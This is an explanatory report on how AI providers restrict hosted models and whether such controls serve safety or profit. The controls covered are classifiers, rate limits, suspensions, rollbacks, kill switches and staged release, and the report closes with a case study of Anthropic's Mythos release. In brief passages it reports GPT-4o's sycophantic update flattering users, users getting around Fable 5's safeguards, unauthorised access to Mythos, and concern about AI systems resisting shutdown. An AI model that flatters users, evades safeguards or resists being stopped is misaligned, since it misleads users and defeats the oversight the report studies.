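# When AI Safety Shutdown and Access Controls Are Used to Divide the Market

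## How a provider can stop, limit or ration an AI model

Most leading AI companies run their best models on their own computers, or on a cloud partner's, and sell access over the internet without giving customers a copy. A company that does this is a provider, and a model run this way is a hosted model. Because every request passes through machines the provider controls, the provider can refuse a request, slow a customer down, swap one version of the model for another or stop answering altogether.

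Safety researchers have asked for providers to be able to stop or limit a model after release. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argued that testing before release will miss some dangers, partly because people keep finding ways to make a released model do more than it could at launch. They advised developers of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) to keep control over access and to write the right to restrict it into customers' contracts. Because these models are also valuable, a provider could use the same controls to favour some customers or hold back a rival, and a government could press the provider to use them for political ends. Disputes of this kind arose in 2025 and 2026, and they are hard to judge without knowing how the controls work.

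### From a request to an answer

Suppose a software firm uses a hosted model to review its code. The firm's program sends a message through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. The message contains the name of a model, the text for the model to work on, and a key that identifies the firm's account. The provider can intervene at five points before an answer comes back.

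A provider can check a customer's account before granting access to a model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asks some customers for company documents or a government identity card before they may use certain models, according to its *API Organization Verification*. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds that the model behind a general name can change and depends on the customer's approved access. Two firms that enter the same name may therefore reach different models.

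A provider can inspect a request with a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, uses classifiers to check every request to Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, these classifiers cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a document that the customer did not write can trigger a block. A classifier can also stop an answer partway through.

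The provider can also choose which version of the model answers and limit how much each account uses it. A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) an account may send in a minute. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that a company could also turn off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across many machines, so there is no single machine to unplug.

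### The controls, from mildest to most severe

Throttling slows a customer without shutting them out. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives two purposes for its limits, to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity". The company sorts customers into tiers by usage history and account standing. The standard limits for its Fable models range from 500,000 to 4 million input tokens a minute. Each standard tier also has a monthly spending cap, between $500 and $200,000. A customer who hits the cap loses access until the next month unless Anthropic raises the cap. Customers on a custom tier have no spending cap and arrange their limits with an account team.

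OpenAI bases its tiers more directly on money, assigning them by total purchases. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists protection against abuse, fair access and the load on its machines as the reasons for having limits. An organisation that has bought $5 of credit can send 1 million tokens a minute to the models Astra, Sol and Terra; one that has bought $500 can send 40 million. A payment record gives OpenAI some evidence of whether a customer is genuine, but $500 would not deter a serious attacker. The tiers look more like a way of sharing out capacity than a test of who is safe.

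Some throttling is a response to danger. If OpenAI's systems flag a series of requests from an account as risky in cybersecurity or biology, the company may run extra checks on every request that account sends to its GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra models, including requests on unrelated topics. The customer can wait, or in some cases retry on a faster and less capable model.

Capability routing means detecting certain kinds of request and either refusing them or passing them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Its classifier could not yet distinguish such requests from ordinary science, and waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. When the classifier flagged a question,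 the system sent it to a weaker model in the Opus line. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, retrained the classifier on them, and measured a fall of about 85% in biology requests sent to the weaker model. Most of the requests caught by the first version were therefore ones Anthropic was willing to allow once it could tell them apart from dangerous ones. Professional drug development remained blocked.

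A suspension temporarily closes all or part of an account. When suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend a customer's access to the models concerned. If a business attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI can cut off only the user responsible, after warnings and human review. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. The suspension lasts seven days, but a customer who thinks it is a mistake can write to support to ask for access to be restored sooner.

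Rollback replaces a model in use with an earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one. The company finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on Friday 25 April 2025, and over the weekend saw that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid breaking something else. A rollback like this affects all users equally, so it is poorly suited to favouring some over others.

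Full shutdown takes several forms in the scheme of O'Brien and colleagues: pulling a model from the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying the model and its data, or barring its return until an independent review approves it. Their two precedents are small. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its abusive output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up, so neither had time to gather customers who depended on it. A shutdown now would break other companies' products and could send those customers to a competitor, which gives a provider a commercial reason to hesitate. (The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 belongs with the government orders discussed later.)

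A provider can take a model away from paying customers by rejecting every request that names it, while the machines keep running. The lack of a plug to pull therefore matters less here than in the case that concerns Axios, an AI system that resists being stopped. The same kind of switch can work at any scale. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one AI agent or an entire company account. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe problems with its agents. At present, its staff must pause a suspect agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

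In a staged release, the provider applies the restriction before launch, so a few users get the model first and others get it later or never. At the extreme, the provider releases it to nobody, as when OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. More often, the provider offers different versions to different groups. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone, with the routing just described, and gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies.

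OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a text-writing model announced in February 2019. It cited the risk of fake news and spam, and at first published only a small version while sharing larger ones with selected researchers. It then published progressively larger versions until the full model came out that November. Anyone could download the published versions, so OpenAI could not withdraw them afterward.

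### One rule for safety and for sales

Apart from a rollback or a cut in power, each of these controls is a rule about who may send what to which model. The rules below, all in force at Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026, take this form but have different origins.

| Who | What they send | To which model | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any customer | A request to build malware | Claude Fable 5 | Refusal, or an answer from a weaker model |
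| Any customer | Certain work on building frontier language models | Claude Fable 5 | Refusal, or an answer from a weaker model |
| An organisation with $500 of past purchases | Anything | OpenAI's Astra, Sol or Terra | Up to 40 million tokens a minute |
| An approved security team | Cybersecurity work | GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals |
| Anyone outside a chosen group | Anything | Claude Mythos 5 | No access |

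Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, gives vetted customers abilities that others do not get. Under OpenAI's instructions, an approved security team sets the field "access_programs.cyber" to "daybreak_blue" in its request, and looser safeguards apply. OpenAI says the reduction in refusals depends on the model and the customer's approved access. The software would not need to change if OpenAI granted that approval to its largest accounts instead of to security teams.

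The two Fable 5 rows of the table show that the same technical mechanism can enforce both safety rules and commercial terms. When a classifier stops a request, Anthropic's system returns a label that gives the reason. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists "cyber" for requests that could enable cyberattacks, "bio" for biological harm, and "frontier_llm" for requests that could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. The "frontier_llm" label is not evidence of deceit, because Anthropic documents it openly and a company may lawfully have both kinds of rule.

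In this report, gating means making access depend on who the customer is. Market segmentation means dividing customers into groups that get different products, prices or terms, and gating is one way to do it. Repurposing means using a control built for safety to reach a commercial or political end. Anyone can observe gating and segmentation from outside, but a claim of repurposing needs more proof because it is about what somebody used a control for.

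That proof is hard to find because a restriction can serve both safety and profit. According to Techzine, for example, OpenAI's identity check seemed intended both to keep out abusers, such as groups allegedly based in North Korea, and to prevent the theft of intellectual property. OpenAI had reportedly investigated whether people linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek had extracted large amounts of data through its API, possibly to train a rival model. A provider may profit from a rule, as a later section explains, but that does not show that it invented the danger.

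### Where the provider's switch does not reach

The controls described so far depend on requests passing through the provider's machines. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its files, so anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues set such models aside because the restrictions they propose are "largely unenforceable" there. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still cut off its own customers, but those customers can move to another host or run the files themselves. The maker can reliably ration access only before publishing the files, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

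A copy that a provider installs on a customer's isolated network falls between the two, and remote commands cannot reach it. Google sells racks of equipment that offer its AI models on the customer's premises and says it built them "to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Software for an isolated site arrives on a portable drive, according to Google's installation guide.

Anthropic has similarly said that it has no visibility into its models, no technical means of controlling them and no kill switch once the Pentagon deploys them. It made this claim in a court filing, covered by Axios' report *Anthropic* (2026), after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and contended that it was meddling in the military use of its technology. Anthropic had an interest in saying so because its case was stronger if it could not interfere, but the claim is plausible for a model on a closed network.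 Even there, a provider keeps some leverage because it can decline to deliver the next version.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation. Whoever issues the authorisations could stop a model on any machine that uses them. This would extend the reach of commercial and political shutdowns as much as that of safety shutdowns.

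### Five questions for each case

Motives are hard to see from outside, so the cases in later sections face questions about things that leave a trace.

1. What set the restriction off? It may have been a measured result, an incident, a complaint from a government or a rival's product launch. A general worry is weaker ground than any finding that the provider can date and describe.

2. Whom did it cover? Unequal treatment proves little by itself. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company discovers that saboteurs are misusing its model and cuts the number of prompts per hour for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. An exemption that follows the size of a contract, or a ban that follows competition more closely than danger, is harder to explain.

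3. Who gained? The sums can be small and still worth noting. Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks under "bio" and "frontier_llm" even when the customer receives no output, and does not charge for those it blocks at the outset under "cyber". Its stated reason is to deter people who probe its safeguards in bulk, and it limits the charge to categories where it measures few mistaken blocks.

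4. What ended it? OpenAI's seven-day suspension runs out on a known date, and Anthropic's biology block shrank when the classifier improved. A restriction that ends when the customer signs a contract or a rival withdraws had a different cause from the one on its label.

5. Who outside the provider could check the reason? A customer whom Fable 5 turns away can usually see which category applied and which model answered instead, but not whether the classifier was right. An organisation that fails OpenAI's verification learns less: the company tells it that further details of the decision are not available.

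## Why a safety restriction can raise profits

A provider that restricts a model can profit from the restriction by charging more for the unrestricted version or by hindering a competitor. Both effects can occur whether or not the restriction also prevents harm. Economists described them decades before anyone sold access to an AI model.

### Selling a worse version on purpose

Versioning means selling a product in several qualities at different prices, so that customers sort themselves by how much they are willing to pay. In *Versioning Information Goods*, Varian (1997) explained why versioning suits products that cost a lot to create and almost nothing to copy. A seller usually cannot tell how much a given customer would pay. If the seller offers a good version at a high price and a poor one at a low price, the customers who care most about quality will choose the good one, and the seller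 need not turn the others away. Varian advised sellers to build the best version first, then remove features to make the cheaper ones.

The poor version may cost just as much to make. IBM's LaserPrinter E printed five pages a minute, half as many as the standard model, because IBM had added a chip to slow it down. Varian took this example from *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996), which uses its title as the term for such products. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) added a Sharp DVD player that could play European discs, but the plastic cover of its remote control hid the necessary button. Some owners cut a hole in the cover. McAfee also sent parcels from Pasadena to four American addresses by FedEx's next-day and second-day services. Three of the four second-day parcels sat in Los Angeles for a day and then travelled as fast as the next-day ones.

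Varian quotes a much older case from the French economist Dupuit, who asked why nineteenth-century railways left third-class carriages without roofs. Roofs were cheap, but Dupuit argued that the companies left them off to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling third.

AI providers already sell different versions of a model that nobody justifies on safety grounds. According to *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (2025), developers can buy the same model at several speeds, and the slow options cost roughly half the standard price. A provider can also make a second version without training a second model, by adding a classifier that blocks certain requests.

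### A worked example

Suppose a provider can sell its model to ten firms and a hundred ordinary users. It can also offer a restricted version that lacks one ability, such as finding weaknesses in software. The firms need that ability for their work, but ordinary users seldom do. The table gives the most each customer would pay, and serving them costs the provider nothing.

| | Full model | Restricted model |
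|---|---|---|
| Each of 10 firms | 200 | 60 |
| Each of 100 ordinary users | 30 | 25 |

If the provider sells only the full model, its best price is 30. All 110 customers buy, and it earns 3,300. At 200, only the firms would buy, and it would earn 2,000.

Now the provider offers ordinary users the restricted model at 25. If it charged firms 200 for the full model, they would gain nothing by buying it, whereas the restricted model is worth 60 to each firm and would leave it 35 better off. The full model must leave each firm at least as well off, so the most the provider can charge for it is 200 − 35 = 165. (At exactly 165 a firm has no preference between the two, and a slightly lower price would make it choose the full model.) The provider earns 100 × 25 from ordinary users and 10 × 165 from firms, a total of 4,150, which is 850 more than it earned without the restriction.

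Shapiro and Varian (1998) give an example of the same form in *Versioning*, except that the cheaper version arrives late instead of lacking an ability. Their seller earns $5,000 by offering information immediately at one price, and $5,400 by adding the delayed version. A staged release also makes some customers wait, so the same reasoning can apply to it.

In the AI example, the firms pay for the provider's gain. Ordinary users pay 5 less for a product that is worth 5 less to them, so they come out even. The firms get the same model as before and pay 135 more each, or 1,350 in all. The total value customers receive, before subtracting what they pay, falls from 5,000 (10 × 200 + 100 × 30) to 4,500 (10 × 200 + 100 × 25). As with the roofless carriages, the seller worsens the cheap product to keep richer customers from buying it.

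### Adding a danger to the example

So far the missing ability has been harmless. Suppose instead that each ordinary user with the full model causes an expected harm of h to other people, where h is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-10,000 chance of a loss of 80,000 gives an h of 8. For simplicity, assume the firms cause no harm.

Selling the full model to everyone is now worth 5,000 − 100h to society, and selling two versions is still worth 4,500. The restriction is better for society only if h exceeds 5. The provider's revenue does not depend on h, as long as other people bear the harm.

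| Expected harm per ordinary user (h) | Provider's gain from restricting | Society's gain from restricting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 850 | −500 |
| 5 | 850 | 0 |
| 8 | 850 | 300 |
| 20 | 850 | 1,500 |

An outsider who sees the two versions and their prices therefore cannot tell which row of the table applies. A provider worried only about harm and a provider interested only in money could offer the same products. Good evidence about h would show whether the restriction was justified, but a provider can impose a justified restriction for the money. Making the provider pay for the harm would not reveal its motive either, because its gain from restricting would rise to 850 + 100h, giving it even more reason to restrict.

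Besanson (2026) comes to a similar conclusion in *The Inference Bottleneck*, a formal model of competition between AI providers and the companies that build on their models. A provider can profit from reserving its best model for chosen partners whether or not the model is dangerous. Whether society gains depends on how much harm open access would cause and how much of it the restriction prevents. (The economist Joshua Gans has modelled early access for defenders, a case for the next section.)

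A restriction can also raise revenue because customers want it. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses bear costs when the AI model they use is unsafe, so they will pay a higher fee for a safer one. A document showing that a provider expected a restriction to raise revenue therefore would not establish whether the provider planned to serve its customers better or to charge them more for what they already had.

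### What identity checks add

The limit of 165 exists because the provider cannot stop a firm from buying the cheap version. If it can tell firms from ordinary users, it can charge each firm 200 and each ordinary user 30 for the same full model, earning 5,000. Nobody gets a worse product, but the customers keep none of the value. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026) show in *Screening in digital monopolies* that, in general, a single seller of digital goods that can see what each buyer would pay gives everyone the best version and takes the whole benefit.

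If a provider could check identities perfectly, it would have no pricing reason for a restriction. Keeping ordinary users on the restricted model would earn it 4,500 instead of 5,000, and an observer could reasonably look for another explanation, such as danger or a wish to hold back a rival. Real checks are much weaker. A company document proves a firm's name but not its budget, and an employee of the firm could open a personal account and pay 30. The firm gains much less from this if personal accounts offer only the restricted model, so a provider with imperfect checks may still want two versions.

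Safety and pricing also require the provider to exclude different people. The provider must keep unvetted people away from the full model for safety, but it must keep firms from buying the cheaper restricted version if it wants to charge them 200. A check only on the full model leaves the limit of 165 in place, because a firm can buy the restricted version instead of applying. Still, a provider that collects company documents for safety reasons gets much of the information it would need to set prices by customer.

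### Raising rivals' costs

Versioning earns money from customers, but a company can also profit by making its competitors less efficient. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, the economists Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sets very low prices to drive a competitor out. Predatory pricing loses money now for an uncertain reward later, and a large company loses it faster than its smaller target. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival survives, because the rival produces less and the company can then raise its price or sell more. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

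Their model has one large firm that sets the price and many small rivals that follow it. The strategy pays if, at the large firm's original output, the market price rises by more than the firm's own average cost. The price rise is:

price rise = increase in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, and σ is the large firm's share of the market. The elasticity ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and εₛ measures how strongly rivals expand their output. If the large firm has half the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, the divisor is 2, so a measure that adds 10 to the rivals' cost per unit raises the price by 5. The large firm gains if the measure adds less than 5 to its own cost per unit. If customers can easily do without the product, ε is large, the price hardly moves and the strategy fails.

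If a safety rule required every provider to vet its customers as the largest provider already does, the largest would pay almost nothing extra, while a small competitor might pay a lot. That would not make the rule bad. Salop and Scheffman point out that consumers can gain from a measure that makes the product more valuable to them, even if the price rises.

Besanson applies the idea to providers that compete with their own customers. Anthropic, for instance, sells its models to companies that make coding tools and also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. A provider in that position could give the other toolmakers slower answers or withhold its best model from them. This is profitable if the profit from users who switch to the provider's own tool exceeds the fees it loses when toolmakers leave. The incentive is stronger when the provider's own product has a high profit margin and when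 a tool's quality depends heavily on the model. It is weaker when toolmakers pay high fees or can easily move to another provider.

Besanson's model implies a gap in service quality between a provider's own products and its rivals'. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Anthropic's figure is low because about 80% of its revenue came from business customers and developers, whom it has a strong reason to keep. Besanson chose several inputs by judgement, so the figures rank the companies by their incentive to favour their own products and do not measure whether they do so. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code.

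A provider's conduct is hard to measure from outside. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected the company of moving computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that the complaints are consistent with a provider cutting quality once customers depend on it, but a shortage of capacity or a change in customers' requests could produce the same complaints. Besanson proposes a test similar to McAfee's parcels, in which an auditor would send identical requests through the provider's own app and its API at the same time of day, and repeat this for months.

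A company can also try to keep a rival out of the market entirely. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models an established developer that chooses how open to make its model. The developer limits openness to keep a rival out only when the cost of entry is in a middle range, because it cannot prevent entry when entry is cheap and does not need to when entry is expensive. Limits on AI research requests, which a later section covers, would directly affect such rivals.

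### When restricting loses money

The provider's gain of 850 in the worked example depends on the numbers chosen. The next table varies one number at a time and shows the value at which selling the full model to everyone at 30 becomes at least as profitable as selling two versions.

| Assumption | In the example | The restriction stops paying at |
|---|---|---|
| What the restricted model is worth to a firm | 60 | 145 or more |
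| What the restricted model is worth to an ordinary user | 25 | About 17 or less |
| Number of ordinary users | 100 | 270 or more |
| Ordinary users who leave because of the restriction | 0 | 34 or more |
| Cost of running classifiers and checks | 0 | 850 or more |
| A competitor's price for an equally good unrestricted model | No competitor | 80 or less |

The top row is an example of a general result that McAfee proved. When both versions cost nothing to supply, selling a damaged version can raise profits only if the customers who would pay most keep a smaller share of the product's value than other customers do. Here the firms keep 30% of the value (60 out of 200) and ordinary users keep 83% (25 out of 30). If the firms also kept 83%, the restricted model would be worth about 167 to them, and the provider could charge them only about 58 for the full one. Its revenue would fall to about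 3,080, less than it earns with one version. A block on professional hacking tools may well meet McAfee's condition, but a clumsy classifier that removes the same share of value for everyone does not.

For a restriction to raise profits, some customers must also be able to buy the full model. If the provider sells only the restricted model, at 25, it earns 2,750, which is 550 less than it would earn by selling the full model to everyone. A restriction without exceptions is therefore better evidence of a safety motive than one that some customers can pay to avoid, although a provider might still accept the lower profit to weaken a rival.

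Competition limits the price of the full model. If a competitor sells an equally good unrestricted model at 80, the provider cannot charge firms more than 80, and the second version no longer brings in anything extra. The competitor could also undo much of the safety benefit, since dangerous users willing to pay can use its model instead. Open-weight models have a similar effect when they are good enough. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that open-weight models match closed ones on several commercially valuable tasks at a small fraction of the cost, and that American firms are moving work to Chinese models to save money. One developer it cites said an hour of coding help cost roughly $10 with a top American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek.

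Competitive pressure on prices seems weakest for the most capable models, which are also the ones providers restrict most. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that the price of a token fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but flagship models showed no clear trend. Du attributes the difference to the high price of models that reason at length before answering. That high price may reflect higher costs as well as weaker competition.

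Damage to reputation is harder to estimate. In the example, the provider would lose its whole gain if suspicion about its motives cut its revenue by slightly more than a fifth. Customers who came to see safety labels as a sales device might also ignore a real warning.

Society can also gain from the restricted version, even when the missing ability is harmless. Suppose there are only 40 ordinary users. A provider with one version would now charge 200 and sell only to the firms, because that earns 2,000, while a price of 30 earns 1,500. With two versions it earns 2,650. The firms pay 165 instead of 200, and the ordinary users, who had no model before, get one at a price they will pay. Deneckere and McAfee showed that a damaged version can leave the seller and every type of buyer better off in this way. As a simple test, Shapiro and Varian (1998) propose in *Policy* that versioning is likely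 to be good for society if it brings in customers whom the seller would not otherwise serve.

Dall'Ara and Sartori find that if restricted versions were banned, a larger share of buyers would get the unrestricted version, but the seller would invest less in its quality. A ban would therefore have a drawback even where there was no danger to prevent.

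## Releasing a model to selected customers first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. The model could find weaknesses in software and write attacks that exploit them, so the company gave it to about 50 organisations to help them repair important code first. Nine weeks later Anthropic was selling a version of the next Mythos model to anyone. Product versions and prices alone cannot show why the public had to wait, but the evidence in this case also includes dated statements, a list of partners and a leaked draft of the announcement.

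### How a customer gets in

Anthropic chose the first Mythos partners itself, but security teams can now apply. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers on 6 October 2026, and teams apply for the tier that suits their work. Life scientists have a separate programme.

Anthropic then vets the applicant. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that each organisation in the second group of partners, admitted in June, first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A partner with weak defences could give attackers a way to reach the model. In April, the AI blogger Zvi noted in *AI #165* that people from an online forum had used Mythos without authorisation despite the vetting.

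An approved account can use a restricted model or have its requests checked by a less strict classifier. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, George Liu reports applying to both Anthropic's programme and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and finding the two similar.

Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a lot to ask of customers who are submitting their own code with unfixed flaws. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run the automated checks on records in the customer's own storage. Until it is ready, eligible security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic keeps no data may keep that agreement.

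The provider removes a customer by withdrawing its approval, after which the customer's next request either fails or goes through the ordinary classifier. Customers can also lose access through no fault of their own, as they did when Mythos 5 became unavailable during the government-ordered shutdown in June. Anthropic first restored it to a set of American organisations that the government had approved.

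OpenAI's Daybreak gives selected customers fewer refusals from a model that others can also buy, whereas Project Glasswing began with a model that only selected customers could buy. Anthropic now does both, because its three tiers also cover Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Google also opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users at first. Carbon is useful well beyond security. In Anthropic's own comparison, it scores 53.9% on a test of business workflows, against 51.4% for Fable 5.2. Restricting access to such a general model can disadvantage many kinds of businesses.

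Early access to a model can decide whether a security company keeps up with its competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that these companies' advantage used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among the first Mythos partners. Competitors that weren't chosen had to work with weaker tools.

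### Who got Mythos, and at what price

The other launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software joined them. Anthropic offered these users up to $100 million in credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
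|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 once credits run out |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more, in over 15 countries | $25 / $125 |
| 9 June | Anyone can buy Fable 5; vetted partners get Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 for both |
| 1 September | Anyone can buy Fable 5.1; Mythos 5.1 stays restricted | $10 / $50 for Fable 5.1 |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for three tiers of access | Depends on the model |
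| After October | Vetted customers get Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 |

The September row comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In August, Anthropic also announced a fund of $35 million in credits to help open-source maintainers secure their software, as described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

### What the partners found and fixed

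By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic had earlier published three examples from its own searches. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. Anthropic says the maintainers have fixed the flaws in all three examples.

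Some of the evidence comes from outside the company. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues cite a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network break-in. They also report that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model turned a set of Firefox weaknesses into 181 usable attacks. Just Security, a website on law and policy, considers this ability to carry out attacks unaided more significant than the ability to find flaws, because carrying out attacks takes human experts so much time.

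The figure of 10,000 is for flaws found, and Anthropic gave no matching figure for flaws repaired. It said in June that the slow part was now verifying, reporting and patching them. For many flaws still awaiting repair in April, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the description of the flaw. This lets outsiders check some of Anthropic's claims, but only after a flaw is repaired and its description released. They can then recalculate the code and confirm that the company had that description in April.

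### Why the public waited nine weeks

Anthropic said it limited the release because the model was dangerous. At launch, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The choice of partners broadly fits this reason. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. However, companies whose software reaches that many people also tend to be large customers, so choosing partners to increase sales would produce a similar list.

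On 2 June Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would need very strong safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built them. But it released Fable 5 seven days later. Anthropic may have wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, then settled for strong but imprecise ones. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate work would go to the weaker Opus 4.8. But the safeguards may not have been strong either. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, an article in the business newsletter Stratechery, says that users apparently got around them shortly after the release.

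A shortage of computing power could also explain the wait. Twelve days before the launch, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft of the announcement. According to The Decoder, the draft described Mythos as "very expensive for us to serve" and included a plan to make it "much more efficient before any general release". The draft also warned of cybersecurity risks, so Anthropic had both reasons in mind before anyone could accuse it of inventing one. The published announcement gave the danger as the reason for restricting access and did not mention the cost of serving the model.

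Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argued in April that Anthropic already had too little capacity for its existing models. Every chip that served Mythos was unavailable for other work, and subscribers who pay a flat fee would have used Mythos heavily. Anthropic's pricing in June supports this argument. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that subscriptions included Fable 5 only until 22 June, after which users had to pay for their usage until the company had enough capacity.

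But limited capacity cannot explain why Mythos 5 remained restricted. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5, so a token should cost about as much to produce from either. The shortage also didn't force Anthropic to choose customers by name in April, since it could have rationed the model by price. Instead, it gave away credits that would buy 800 billion output tokens at its list price.

Stratechery suggested that limiting the release also protects Anthropic from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Such accounts would be hard to hide in a programme with 50 known members. Slower copying would serve revenue, because cheap open-weight competitors would arrive later and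 Anthropic could charge more in the meantime, and safety, because attackers would wait longer for a comparable model. The evidence that Anthropic delayed wider release for this reason is weaker than the evidence about capacity, because it rests on Stratechery's reading of Anthropic's interests.

From 9 June, Anthropic had a control for each of these concerns. It charged subscribers by usage to manage capacity, and it sent requests about cyberattacks and biology, along with attempts at distillation, to Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Fable 5 gives worse answers about building the most advanced AI, a limit that the next section examines. Because other controls addressed capacity and distillation, danger is the best explanation for keeping Mythos 5 restricted. For the nine weeks before 9 June, good evidence supports both danger and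 capacity as explanations.

The prices are also evidence against a plan to profit from two versions. In the previous section's example, the provider gained by charging firms more for the unrestricted model. Anthropic charged the same for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5. It might still gain if vetted customers buy more or sign larger contracts, but it gave up the most direct way to profit. Its partners also included Google, which develops rival models. Google is not a typical rival, because it invests in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, but a company determined to hold competitors back would be unlikely to include it.

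### The case against the warnings

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, saw the June release as proof that the April warnings were a sales technique. Anthropic had called the model too dangerous to release, its valuation had risen, and two months later anyone could buy it "for the right price". Marcus compared this with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and others who wrote the GPT-2 announcement later moved to Anthropic, and Marcus thinks they have used the same sequence of "scare, hype, release" ever since.

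The comparison with GPT-2 is fair in one respect, because both times the companies made alarming predictions and the public got a model within months. But OpenAI eventually published GPT-2 in full, while Anthropic still sells the unrestricted Mythos only to vetted customers. The repaired flaws and the British test are also better evidence of danger than a general worry about fake news. Marcus's observation that the world had not ended is weak evidence either way, because the early repairs may have prevented an unknown number of attacks.

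Stratechery had compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf, but noted that the wolf does come in the story. It listed the company's commercial reasons for restricting Mythos, but still supported using the model to repair software first. After using Fable 5, its author accepted that the model was probably better at finding and exploiting weaknesses and that the cautious release had been justified.

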